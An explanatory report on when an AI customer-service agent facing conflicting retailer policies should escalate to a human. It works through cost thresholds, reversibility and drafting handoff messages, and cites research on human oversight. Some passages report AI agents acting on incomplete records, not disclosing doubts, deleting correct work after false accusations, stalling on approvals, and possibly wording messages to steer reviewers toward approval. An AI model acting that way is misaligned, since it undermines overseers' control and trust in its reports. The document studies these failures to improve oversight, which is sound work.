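Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyzes a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one partway through. The small model keeps updating its estimate of the probability that it will succeed. If it compares only handing over now with finishing the task alone, it should hand over when that probability is below

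*q* − *γ*/*L* + (remaining steps × *κ*)/*L*,

where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right, *γ* the cost of handing over, *L* the cost of an error and *κ* the cost of each further step.

If a supervisor who is right 90% of the time replaces the stronger model, the lamp's threshold is still 0.9 − 10/400 = 87.5% when no steps remain. With ten steps left at $1 each, the threshold rises to 90%, because finishing alone would cost another $10.

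This rule doesn't account for what the agent might learn by continuing. Suppose the agent can search the retailer's old rulings for $1, and there is a 30% chance that one of them settles the lamp case. Escalating immediately costs $50: $10 for the review and $40 for the supervisor's errors. Searching first costs $1, plus the same $50 in the 70% of cases where no ruling settles the question, for an average of $36. The agent should therefore search first, even though its confidence is below the threshold.

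Shaikh proves that the best policy still has a threshold at every step, though it can rise or fall over time. It is better to hand over early when steps are expensive and to wait when useful evidence is likely to arrive. In a simulation with 40 cheap steps, the best threshold stayed between 2% and 8% until the last step, then jumped to 75% because no more evidence could arrive. The simple rule started at 83% and handed over 68% of tasks, compared with 40% for the best policy. It was also less accurate (93.4% against 96.0%) and more expensive.

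Both rules fail if the model is confident when it's wrong. When Shaikh made some failing tasks look like successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the model handed over fewer tasks. A test with real coding models supported the general approach, but it used a constant threshold, so the evidence for the changing threshold still comes only from theory and simulation.

Unlike a stronger model, a human supervisor is not always available, so the agent needs to ask early enough for someone to read the case and answer before the deadline. If the supervisor leaves at 5:00 and needs ten minutes, an agent that starts a 20-minute search at 4:45 may lose its chance to ask. It should send the question before starting the search and withdraw it if the search succeeds.

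### When nobody answers

The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* warns that agents can stall indefinitely if approval requests have no time limit. It recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default, and monitoring the length of the queue.

Suppose the head of operations is away for ten days, and a deputy with the authority to rule on refunds is right 90% of the time. Whether the agent should ask the deputy or wait for the head depends on how much harm the delay would do.

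| Option | Average cost if waiting costs $3 a day | Average cost if waiting costs $10 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the head of operations | $40 | $110 |
| Ask the deputy now | $50 | $50 |
| Act on the agent's own reading | $80 | $80 |

Asking the deputy helps only if their authority extends to the fraud policy.

A provisional action reduces the cost of waiting without settling the conflict. Suppose logging the claim and telling the customer when to expect an answer cuts the daily cost from $10 to $5. Waiting then costs $60 instead of $110, though the deputy is still the better choice.

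If nobody knows when the head of operations will reply, an agent with authority to decide can reconsider each day whether to keep waiting. A correct ruling saves the $80 expected cost of acting alone, less $10 for the review, for a net saving of $70. Waiting one more day is worthwhile if the chance of an answer that day, multiplied by $70, exceeds the cost of the delay. If a day's delay costs $3, a 5% chance is enough, but if it costs $20, the chance has to be about 29%.

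An agent without that authority needs a default that the policy owner set in advance. For example, the head of operations could write that if nobody rules within five business days, the agent should pay accident claims of up to $500 and record both readings. The retailer should count how often the agent uses this default, because if it applies to most fire claims, it has become the policy on them.

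The default also has to come from someone who has considered the conflict. If the retailer's software rejects any payment that nobody approves within 48 hours, every unanswered conflict ends in favor of the fraud policy.

### When blocking does harm

Waiting, like refusing, isn't neutral if the delay produces one of the disputed outcomes. Suppose a customer asks at 4:00 to change the delivery address on a $500 order that leaves the warehouse at 6:00. One policy allows changes until dispatch, while another can be read as forbidding them on expensive orders. If the agent does nothing until a supervisor replies the next morning, the parcel goes to the old address, just as it would have under the stricter reading.

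The agent should work out what will happen if nobody answers. Here, it could ask the warehouse to hold the parcel for a day, which keeps both outcomes possible. If the parcel contained medicine the customer needed that night, holding it could do more harm than sending it to either address, so the retailer would need someone on call or a default written for such cases.

In the lamp case, blocking for a few days is fairly harmless if the agent has logged the claim. But if the retailer's 60-day limit applies to approval rather than to the claim, and the head of operations returns on day 62, blocking has the same effect as refusing the claim.

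### Real deadlines and claimed urgency

The agent can check that the parcel's deadline is real. The warehouse schedule lists the departure time, the customer can't alter that schedule, and the retailer can't easily recall the parcel after it leaves. A customer who writes "I need this today" gives the agent none of that information. In *DiscernBench*, urgent wording changed some of the models' answers without making them more accurate on average.

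The customer may still be telling the truth. Someone who has just lost their home might need the $400 for a hotel that night, and no company record would show it. The agent can ask the customer what will happen if the answer comes tomorrow, and look for anything that confirms the reply, such as a booking or a notice from a landlord.

When a request is really urgent, waiting does more harm, but the agent's confidence is still 80%, so it should first look for a faster reviewer or a provisional action. Moving a request to the front of the queue on an unverified claim of urgency makes other customers wait longer and rewards people for writing "urgent".

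## How stakes, reversibility and clarity should change the threshold

Stakes and reversibility change the escalation threshold because they affect how much harm a mistake would do. Clarity affects how likely the agent is to interpret the policies correctly and whether it notices the conflict.

### Stakes

The table shows how the threshold rises with the cost of an error when a review costs $10. The last column shows how much more an agent loses on average for each percentage point of overconfidence when it acts but should have asked.

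| Error cost | Threshold if the reviewer is always right | Threshold if the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time | Extra loss per point of overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50% | 40% | $0.20 |
| $100 | 90% | 80% | $1 |
| $400 | 97.5% | 87.5% | $4 |
| $10,000 | 99.9% | 89.9% | $100 |

If the reviewer is fallible, the threshold approaches the reviewer's accuracy, not 100%, as the stakes rise. An agent that is 92% confident about a $10,000 dispute loses $800 on average by acting and $1,010 by asking a supervisor who is right 90% of the time. Both losses are unacceptable, so the retailer should find a better reviewer.

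Small errors in confidence matter most near 100%, because the threshold is that high only when the stakes are large. A drop in confidence from 99.9% to 99% makes a mistake ten times as likely. In a $10,000 dispute, that raises the average cost of acting from $10 to $100.

Models' confidence isn't accurate enough to determine when they should escalate. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on trivia, logic, reading and other questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34.2% chance of being right but were right only 9.6% of the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) asked models for ranges that should contain the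 right answer with a given probability. As the requested probability rose, the share of ranges that contained the answer often levelled off well below that probability.

Newer models may be better calibrated, but the retailer would struggle to confirm it. Showing with 95% confidence that a model meets a 99.9% threshold would take 2,995 decisions without an error, compared with 119 for the lamp's threshold.

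An agent may also fail to take the stakes into account. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one respect. Depending on the model, the share of runs in which it chose to act fell by 0 to 65 percentage points when the stakes were higher, and by 17 to 63 points when the action was irreversible. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with human annotators more often than any other model, yet its rate of acting didn't change in any of the 12 pairs about stakes. These figures are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else.

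### Option value

The theory of irreversible decisions comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and Claude Henry's work from the same year analyzed choices such as whether to build on wild land.

Suppose a town can build on a meadow now or decide next year. The building would be worth $200,000. Next year, the town will learn whether the meadow is worth $300,000 as a nature reserve or nothing, and the two are equally likely. If the town had to choose now, it would build, because the reserve is worth only $150,000 on average. If it waits, it can choose the reserve when that is worth $300,000 and build otherwise, for an average value of 0.5 × $300,000 + 0.5 × $200,000 = $250,000. The extra $50,000 is the option value of waiting, so the town should wait unless the delay would cost it more than that.

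Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes option value in a form equivalent to

E[max(value of building, value of preserving)] − max(E[value of building], E[value of preserving]).

This is never negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. It has the same form as the gain from deferring in the off-switch game, which was $80 for the lamp. Fisher stresses that waiting has option value only if the decision-maker learns something while waiting and can still act on it. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that the case for keeping options open also applies widely to choices of degree, such as how much to build.

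Sending $400 to the customer's bank gives up the option to change the decision after learning more. A provisional action can keep that option open and still give the customer something now. But the option is useful only if someone looks at the case again, because otherwise the retailer learns nothing that would lead it to undo the action.

### Store credit for the lamp

Suppose the agent thinks the retailer should pay, and it can issue $400 in store credit that the retailer can withdraw. If there is a 10% chance that the customer spends the credit before anyone corrects a mistake, the expected cost of an error falls from $400 to $40, and the confidence threshold falls to 1 − 10/40 = 75%. At 80% confidence, the agent may issue the credit and report it if the head of operations allows credit in disputed cases.

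Acting now costs $8 on average and asking costs $10. Acting saves only $2, so the report should go in a digest rather than interrupt anyone. But the supervisor has to read the digest soon. If half of customers would spend the credit before the supervisor reads it, the error cost is $200 and the threshold is 95%, so the agent should ask. The agent should also tell the customer that the credit is provisional, because losing it without warning could be worse than waiting.

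*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that allows this. An agent may act if it has confirmed every assumption behind the action, if the user has settled any doubt, or if it discloses the doubt while the action can still be undone. To test disclosure, the researchers gave 13 models a tool for undoing their actions. Models that had held back before became more willing to act, but 11 of the 12 that acted told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs where they acted. These weren't the newest models, but the retailer should still have the credit tool file the report automatically.

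### When a step is hard to undo

Some steps are reversible only in theory. The retailer could pay $400 and ask for it back if the payment was a mistake. If asking costs $50 in staff time and works 30% of the time, the error cost is $400 + $50 − $120 = $330. This lowers the threshold only slightly, to 97%. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly classifies an action as irreversible if compensating for it would be prohibitively expensive.

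Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for fully restoring an earlier state:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever took the action can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Store credit fails the last requirement because the customer has already seen it. Withdrawing it is therefore a form of compensation, and the $40 should account for the customer's disappointment as well as the chance that they spend the credit.

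Later events can make a step harder to undo. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased changes that someone else had made since. The retailer would have a similar problem if the customer had spent $100 of the credit on a new lamp.

Even people who study reversibility find it hard to label which actions can be undone. Sufi rated the reversibility of 148 software tools on a five-level scale, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and compared the ratings with the project's draft labels. The two matched for 75 tools, and Sufi rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft did. One reviewer with AI assistance can't establish which ratings are right, but a company should check its own labels before relying on them.

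### Many small mistakes

An agent can also do a lot of damage through small steps that are each easy to undo. *POLAR* (2026), a system for checking tool calls, combines a pass-or-fail test with a cumulative measure of loss across a sequence of calls.

The retailer needs a running total of expected costs for each unanswered policy question. Issuing credit for one burned lamp is expected to cost $8. A second claim that depends on the same reading of the policy brings the total to $16, and one $10 ruling from a human would settle both. The agent should therefore escalate by the second claim, or at the first if it expects more.

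### When the harm from delay is also permanent

Option value doesn't always favor waiting. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible as well as its benefits, as when money is spent on equipment that has only one use.

Suppose a customer orders $90 of flowers for a funeral tomorrow. One policy guarantees same-day dispatch for funeral orders, while another requires a 24-hour hold after a change of billing address. The retailer can't undo sending flowers to a fraudster or missing the funeral.

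Suppose the agent is 80% confident that the policy owner would send the flowers, and wrongly holding them past the funeral would do $300 of harm. Sending them costs 0.2 × $90 = $18 on average, while holding them costs 0.8 × $300 = $240. If a reliable reviewer can answer before the van leaves, the agent should spend $10 to ask. Otherwise, it should send the flowers if it has the authority.

### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

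Some mistakes are so serious that no later success can make up for them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyzes an agent that has to avoid such mistakes while it is still learning. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances across rounds. Because the chances multiply, an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 5,000 rounds without a catastrophe.

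Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent can't be sure of staying safe unless it keeps asking a mentor for help. If the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero, then in the worst case it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where asking about one region reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most regions, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up to a near-certain catastrophe.

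An agent can ask its mentor rarely if the mentor's policy is learnable. In an algorithm by Plaut and colleagues, the agent mostly follows a standard learning method, but it asks occasionally at random and whenever the situation is unlike every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor both fall to zero. Gulati and colleagues cite this line of work as proof that agents must ask in proportion to the number of rounds or risk catastrophe, but they leave out this positive result.

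The positive result depends on several assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy and answers immediately. The mentor can be imperfect, but the guarantee is only that the agent will become nearly as safe as the mentor.
- The agent knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's. The set must be simple enough to learn by standard measures, and one version of the result also requires some randomness in which situations arise.
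- What the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The possible loss is at most proportional to the difference between the situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.

The agent doesn't have to observe how risky its actions were, because it learns only from the mentor's answers.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in settings where some errors are permanent.

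The theorem guarantees only a slow decline in how often the agent asks questions. If a single number describes each situation, halving the bound on the share of rounds with a question takes about 64 times as many rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. If ten numbers describe each situation, it takes about 4.4 trillion times as many. The algorithm may do better than this bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will need less help within any realistic period.

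Policies can also break the assumptions. The head of operations may change the rules, so the mentor isn't fixed. Two delivery addresses a mile apart may be on opposite sides of a border, with sanctions on only one side. The agent would then make a serious mistake by applying the ruling on one address to the other, unless its description of the cases treats them as very different.

The algorithm still suggests a sensible rule for serious conflicts, such as whether to give a customer's address to someone who claims to be a relative. The agent should ask a human when the case is unlike any the policy owner has settled, even if the agent is confident.

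### Clear rules and clear conflicts

An agent may understand a rule clearly and still be unsure whether it conflicts with another, or it may see plainly that two rules conflict even though both are vague. These cases differ in how easily the agent can spot the conflict and how likely it is to choose correctly.

| Case | The rules | The conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A customer returns a $150 coat bought with a gift card. Refunds for gift-card purchases must go to a gift card, and refunds above $100 must go to a bank account. | Clear | Plain |
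| A customer wants a $400 refund for the burned lamp. | Mostly clear | Doubtful, because the fraud policy may not cover fires |
| A customer reports a broken $80 vase after three days. The retailer pays for damage reported "promptly" and refuses claims after an "unreasonable delay". | Vague | Doubtful |
| A regular customer asks for a goodwill payment. Agents must be generous to loyal customers and keep such payments to a minimum. | Vague | Plain |

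The conflict over the coat refund is easy to detect, but the text gives the agent no basis for choosing, so its confidence in either option should be about 50%. If sending the refund to the wrong place costs $60 to fix, acting costs $30 on average, so the agent should ask.

Lawyers have tie-breakers for these cases, such as preferring the more specific rule or the later one. These don't help much with the coat, because one rule is specific about the payment method and the other about the amount, and the retailer may never have intended the later rule to override the earlier one. The purpose of a rule can be a better guide. If one policy requires agents to ship replacements within a day and another forbids shipping recalled goods, any sensible employee would follow the recall. So the right answer may be obvious even when two policies plainly contradict each other and their text doesn't settle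 which one applies.

In the vase dispute, by contrast, both rules are vague, but nearly everyone would call three days prompt. If the agent is 95% confident, it is above the 87.5% threshold for an $80 dispute and should pay. If the customer had waited 25 days, the agent might be only 50% confident and should ask. A vague rule is a reason to escalate only when the case is close to the borderline.

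Zhao and colleagues quote a rule that seems stricter, from the American Law Institute's 1958 summary of agency law. Under it, an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily isn't authorized to act. Read literally, the rule would require the agent to ask about the vase, since somebody could call three days slow. It is more workable if it covers only interpretations that an informed employee could defend.

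The lamp case may be the most dangerous kind, because an agent can read one policy, find it clear and never consider the other. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem with records. When a search displayed one matching reservation but indicated that there were two, 23 of 36 earlier models acted on the visible one in more than half of runs. Only 6 did so when the search displayed both. The newest Claude and GPT models never acted in either condition. If the same is true of rules, customers will be better protected when the agent sees both clauses than when it sees one and a note that "other restrictions may apply".

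### Thresholds and fixed lists

A company can apply a sliding threshold, which depends on the stakes of each case, or keep a fixed list of actions that always go to a person. The sliding threshold is more flexible because it lets the agent settle a $12 dispute and escalate a $400 one, even if both require the same tool. The company can also change the threshold to suit its workload. According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight.

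Lists can be too broad. Under the design in *Think Before You Act* (2026), a person must confirm every irreversible action, even if it appears to comply with the rules. At the retailer, that could include every $12 refund. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs, a fixed rule that distinguished only between reading and changing data would have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per run. A list also misses any dangerous action that nobody thought to include.

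The main argument for lists is that they don't rely on the agent's confidence. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that had done a task correctly and were then falsely accused of a mistake. Some deleted or reversed good work in response. A gate reduced this overcorrection from 41.9% to 11.9% by blocking irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again. Even with the gate, agents often admitted to mistakes they hadn't made. A written rule requiring evidence reduced overcorrection almost as much, to 13.2%.

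Models also seem good at following explicit rules about when to ask. In Pochampally's tests, three models scored between 97.3% and 100% when a written policy determined the answer. They had trouble when it was unclear what the user had authorized. But such rules can settle only whether a person must decide, not which policy prevails.

Fixed rules and case-by-case judgment work well together. *A2H* (2026), a protocol for agents to contact people, combines a confidence threshold with mandatory approval for flagged actions, such as deleting a database or transferring funds. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes fixed rules for restricted actions and a model's judgment for ambiguous ones, and gives the agent more autonomy as it proves reliable. The paper illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

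The retailer could base its list on its agent's track record. If it has checked *n* similar, independent decisions and found no errors, it can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below about 3/*n*. Acting is then cheaper than a review costing *R* if the error cost is below

*n* × *R* / 3.

If a human review costs $10, 30 checks without an error support letting the agent decide disputes of up to about $100 alone, and 119 support a limit of about $400. Larger disputes would go to a person however confident the agent was, and the limit would rise as the record grew. Decisions that the policy owner hasn't delegated should also go to a person, as should cases involving harms that nobody can price.

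### A combined decision table

The table below assumes that a review costs $10, that the reviewer is always right, and that the head of operations has delegated these decisions unless noted otherwise. The confidence figures are invented, and in practice the retailer would have to check them against its own rulings.

| Case | Can the retailer undo it? | Error cost | Threshold | Confidence | What the agent should do |
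|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed mug | No, but little is at stake | $12 | 17% | 60% | Decide and record both readings |
| Vase reported after three days | No | $80 | 87.5% | 95% | Pay |
| Coat bought with a gift card | At a cost | $60 | 83% | 50% | Escalate |
| Lamp, paid in cash | Hardly ever | $400 | 97.5% | 80% | Escalate |
| Lamp, paid in store credit | Usually | $40 | 75% | 80% | Issue the credit and report it |
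| 50 burned lamps, paid in store credit | Usually | $2,000 in total | 99.5% | 80% | Escalate one question for all 50 |
| Refund to a business customer | No | $10,000 | 99.9% | 99.95% | Escalate, because nobody can verify the confidence figure |
| Lamp, with no authority to choose a policy or issue credit | Either way | Any | Not applicable | Any | Escalate |

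## How to put a conflict to a human reviewer and use the answer

An agent that escalates the lamp case has to send a message that lets the reviewer decide the case. The wording can affect how often the reviewer is wrong. If a clearer message cut the reviewer's error rate from 20% to 10%, it would save an average of $40 in a $400 dispute, while two extra minutes of reading would cost about $1.33 at $40 an hour.

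### What the reviewer needs

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action, without the reasoning, data or possible consequences. Reviewers of a policy conflict also need a few more details.

| What to include | Why it matters | For the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| The decision required | A request to approve a payment hides the question about policy. | Does the $300 limit cover goods destroyed by accident? |
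| The exact clauses and their sources | A paraphrase may already contain an interpretation. | A sentence from each policy, with links to both documents |
| The facts | The reviewer shouldn't have to repeat the agent's research. | $400 paid, claim made on day 45, only ashes left, no earlier ruling |
| Each defensible reading at its strongest | A weak argument for one side makes the choice look easy. | The best case for paying and the best case for refusing |
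| The consequences of each option, and whether anyone can undo them | The reviewer may prefer the mistake that is easier to correct. | The retailer can pay later but probably can't recover a payment. |
| The deadline | The reviewer has other work to fit around it. | Friday at 5:00 |
| What happens without a reply | Silence can produce one of the disputed outcomes. | The question goes to a deputy, and the claim stays open. |

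AWS recommends storing the agent's full reasoning where the reviewer can open it, and highlighting the main factors so the reviewer doesn't have to search through raw logs. This works well for policy conflicts, as long as the reviewer can answer from the short message alone.

### A poor handoff and a good one

A poor message about the lamp might look like this:

> A customer who had a house fire is asking for a $400 refund on a damaged lamp. The claim is within the 60-day window. Is it OK to approve the refund?

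Everything in it is accurate, but it mentions only the rule that supports paying, so a supervisor would probably say yes without learning that the fraud policy exists.

A better message takes about a minute to read:

> To: Head of operations
>
> Question: Does the fraud policy's $300 limit apply when an accident has destroyed the item?
>
> Facts: A customer paid $400 for a lamp and claimed a refund on day 45. The lamp burned in a house fire, and a photo shows only ashes. Nothing suggests a false claim. No earlier ruling mentions accidents.
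>
> Returns policy, section 2: "Customers receive a full refund for damaged goods within 60 days."
>
> Fraud policy, section 4: "Do not refund more than $300 unless the customer returns the item."
>
> For paying: The returns policy covers damaged goods and doesn't exclude any cause of damage. The $300 limit seems meant to stop people from claiming a refund and keeping the goods, which this customer can't do.
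>
> For refusing: The fraud policy's only exception is for returned items, and this customer can't return the lamp. Staff can't inspect ashes, so people could easily abuse an exception for fires.
>
> Consequences: If we pay, we probably can't recover the $400. If we refuse, the customer doesn't get the $400, but we can pay later if someone reopens the claim.
>
> Deadline: Friday at 5:00. The claim is on record, so the 60-day limit won't affect it. If you don't reply, the question goes to your deputy, and the claim stays open.
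>
> Please reply with your decision, your reason, and whether it applies to similar claims.

The agent sends this version to the head of operations, who owns both policies. It asks for a reason because an answer of "pay" alone could be an interpretation of the policy or a favor to one customer.

### What hospitals have learned about handoffs

Hospitals have for years studied a similar problem, which arises when doctors and nurses hand their patients over to colleagues at the end of a shift. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government evidence review, quotes a definition of this handoff as a transfer of information "along with authority and responsibility". It also cites an estimate that communication failures contributed to more than 1,700 deaths in US hospitals over five years.

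One common format, SBAR, stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Another, I-PASS, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (including plans for what might go wrong) and synthesis, in which the receiver sums up what they have heard.

The best-known study of I-PASS, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), covered 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals.

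| | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harmful events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable harmful events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes per patient for a spoken handoff | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while handoffs took about as long as before. Non-preventable harm barely changed, as one would expect if better handoffs caused the improvement. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites, and the study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so something else could have contributed. The hospitals also trained their doctors, observed their handoffs and ran a campaign to maintain the new habits, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the format.

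Later evidence is weaker. *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025) rated the evidence as moderate for I-PASS and low for SBAR. Most of the favorable results for I-PASS come from its developers. Two randomized trials found no significant benefit to patients, although some of their measures, such as length of stay, may not be sensitive to handoffs. In a German trial, doctors in seven intensive care wards used either an extended SBAR checklist or a control checklist about matters such as insurance and vaccinations. Deaths, readmissions and length of stay didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

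Structure seems to get more information across. *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (AHRQ PSNet, 2017) summarizes a meta-analysis that found this, with the caution that structured handoffs can take longer and still omit things.

An AI agent can follow a fixed format more easily than it can fill it in correctly. McCarthy and colleagues describe a review in which staff learned to follow SBAR closely in classrooms but improved only slightly or moderately on real wards. For an agent, software can block any message with an empty field, but it can't detect that a field is wrong or that the agent missed a third relevant policy.

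The agent could also use the synthesis step by restating the head of operations' ruling before acting on it: "The $300 limit doesn't apply to any item destroyed by accident, whatever its price. Is that right?" The head of operations might then notice that the ruling would cover a $10,000 chandelier.

The error rates from hospital handoffs don't apply to an agent's escalations. A nurse who takes over a patient keeps watching that patient and can discover what the handoff left out, whereas the head of operations makes one decision and may never look at the lamp again. Hospital handoffs also mostly pass on facts and tasks, while the agent has to present a disagreement fairly. Researchers tested SBAR as a whole, so their results don't show whether its final part, the recommendation, helps or misleads the receiver.

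### Whether the agent should recommend an answer

The good message leaves out the agent's own view. Including it could save the reviewer time and give them a specific argument to check. It could also prevent mistakes if the agent is more reliable than the reviewer. Suppose a supervisor who doesn't know the policies well would be wrong 30% of the time when deciding alone, and the agent 20% of the time. If the supervisor adopts the agent's reading in half of cases, their error rate falls to 25%.

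If the supervisor alone would be wrong only 10% of the time, the same deference raises the error rate to 15%. That adds $20 to the average cost of a $400 dispute, so at $40 an hour the recommendation would have to save half an hour to be worthwhile. In a $12 dispute that the agent escalated only because it lacked authority, the deference costs 60 cents, so saving a minute is enough.

A recommendation also makes agreement less informative. Suppose the supervisor and the agent decide independently, with error rates of 10% and 20%.

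- They agree and are right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases.
- They agree and are wrong in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of cases.
- They disagree in the other 26%.

When the supervisor and the agent agree, they are right about 97% of the time. When they disagree, the supervisor is right only 69% of the time, so the retailer could send those cases to the head of operations. This check doesn't work if the supervisor sees the agent's answer first, because the supervisor may agree out of deference. Even when the supervisor answers independently, both are reading the same unclear text and may make the same mistake, so their accuracy when they agree is probably below 97%.

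How much people defer depends partly on when they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people look at photos of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. Some worked alone. Others got suggestions from a simulated AI system in one of five ways:

- with an explanation, immediately
- with an explanation and, when the system was unsure, a confidence figure
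- only if they clicked to see the suggestion
- only after they had made a first decision, which they could then change
- only after a 30-second wait

The last three designs are "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgments to make people think. Together they significantly reduced overreliance compared with the two designs that showed the suggestion immediately, but people still followed some bad suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a retailer that introduces such a step should expect complaints. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy demanding thought, so the supervisors who most need the step may benefit least from it.

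This experiment is only a rough guide to policy conflicts, because the researchers knew in advance which answers about the meals were better. However, deciding first also reduced overreliance in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles.

Showing the reasoning behind a recommendation is less of a safeguard than it seems. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely analyze each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the system is. Mitchell and colleagues describe similar habits among users of language models, who take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

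Presenting both sides seems to help. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check factual claims. Those who read a language model's explanation worked faster than those who read search results and were about as accurate, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. People who read explanations both for and against the claim had less of this overreliance, but did no better than those who read search results. The lamp message should therefore give both arguments, though the full text of the clauses may be just as useful.

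On balance, the agent should recommend an answer when the reviewer can check it quickly, for example because an earlier ruling covers the same question. A recommendation also makes sense when little is at stake, or when the agent has a better record than the reviewer on that kind of conflict. The agent should not recommend an answer when the policy owner has to set a priority, as with the lamp. The head of operations hasn't thought about fires, so the agent's view could easily become the starting point for theirs.

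A compromise is to reveal the recommendation after the reviewer has recorded an answer. Mitchell and colleagues note that this also records the reviewer's independent judgment. If the answer differs from the recommendation, the reviewer can look again.

### How wording can tilt a ruling

An agent can influence the reviewer without recommending anything. If training rewards messages that are easy to approve, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, the agent might describe the lamp in a way that leads the reviewer to let it finish the job.

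The wording of a loss affects which option people choose. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safer program was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it. When the same program was described as letting 400 people die, 22% chose it. Similarly, "we would lose $400" and "the customer would lose $400" are both fair descriptions of a mistake about the lamp, but a message that includes only one of them favors one policy.

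Quoting a policy selectively can hide the conflict altogether. The airline policy that Cao audited bans changing basic-economy flights but allows cabin changes "without changing the flights." If the agent left out that phrase, an upgrade would look like an obvious way around the ban.

| Source of bias | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | The case for paying always comes first. | Randomize the order, then compare how often reviewers choose the first option and the second. |
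| Selective quotation | The agent quotes a rule but omits its exception. | Have software match each quotation to the source, and show the whole clause with its neighbors. |
| Loss wording | The message mentions only what the retailer would lose. | State what each option costs the retailer and the customer, in the same terms. |
| A default that finishes the task | "The refund will go out at 5:00 unless you object." | Keep both outcomes open, or use a default that the policy owner chose in advance. |

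A cautious default can be biased too, because blocking the refund indefinitely would favor the fraud policy.

The retailer can test a whole message by showing it to employees who don't know the agent's view and asking them to guess which answer the agent prefers. If they guess correctly much more than half the time over a few dozen messages, the wording is revealing the agent's preference. Some imbalance may be legitimate because one reading can have better arguments, so the retailer should find out what the employees based their guesses on before rewriting anything.

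### Recording the conflict with CHAP

An agent also needs a way to record why it didn't decide. In CHAP, the draft protocol that Shahid and colleagues published in June 2026, an agent can send an abstain.declare message with a category such as policy_conflict, insufficient_evidence or authority_boundary. A program called the coordinator records the abstention before it escalates the case. This distinguishes a deliberate abstention from a crash, a timeout or an answer given with low confidence.

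The categories let the retailer count the reasons for escalations. If its agent declares 30 policy conflicts in a month and 20 involve the fraud policy, the head of operations knows which document to fix. The lamp case could go under either policy_conflict or authority_boundary, so the counts would be unreliable without a convention for choosing between them. The label also doesn't describe the conflict, so the agent would still have to attach a message like the one above.

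If the reviewer changes something the agent drafted, CHAP can store the exact edit, the reason and the policies involved. An optional flag shows whether the reviewer kept the underlying decision. If a supervisor changes a refusal to a refund, that suggests the agent misread the policies. Making the refusal letter kinder doesn't suggest this, because the decision stays the same. Shahid and colleagues warn against treating even these corrections as the right answer, because reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent.

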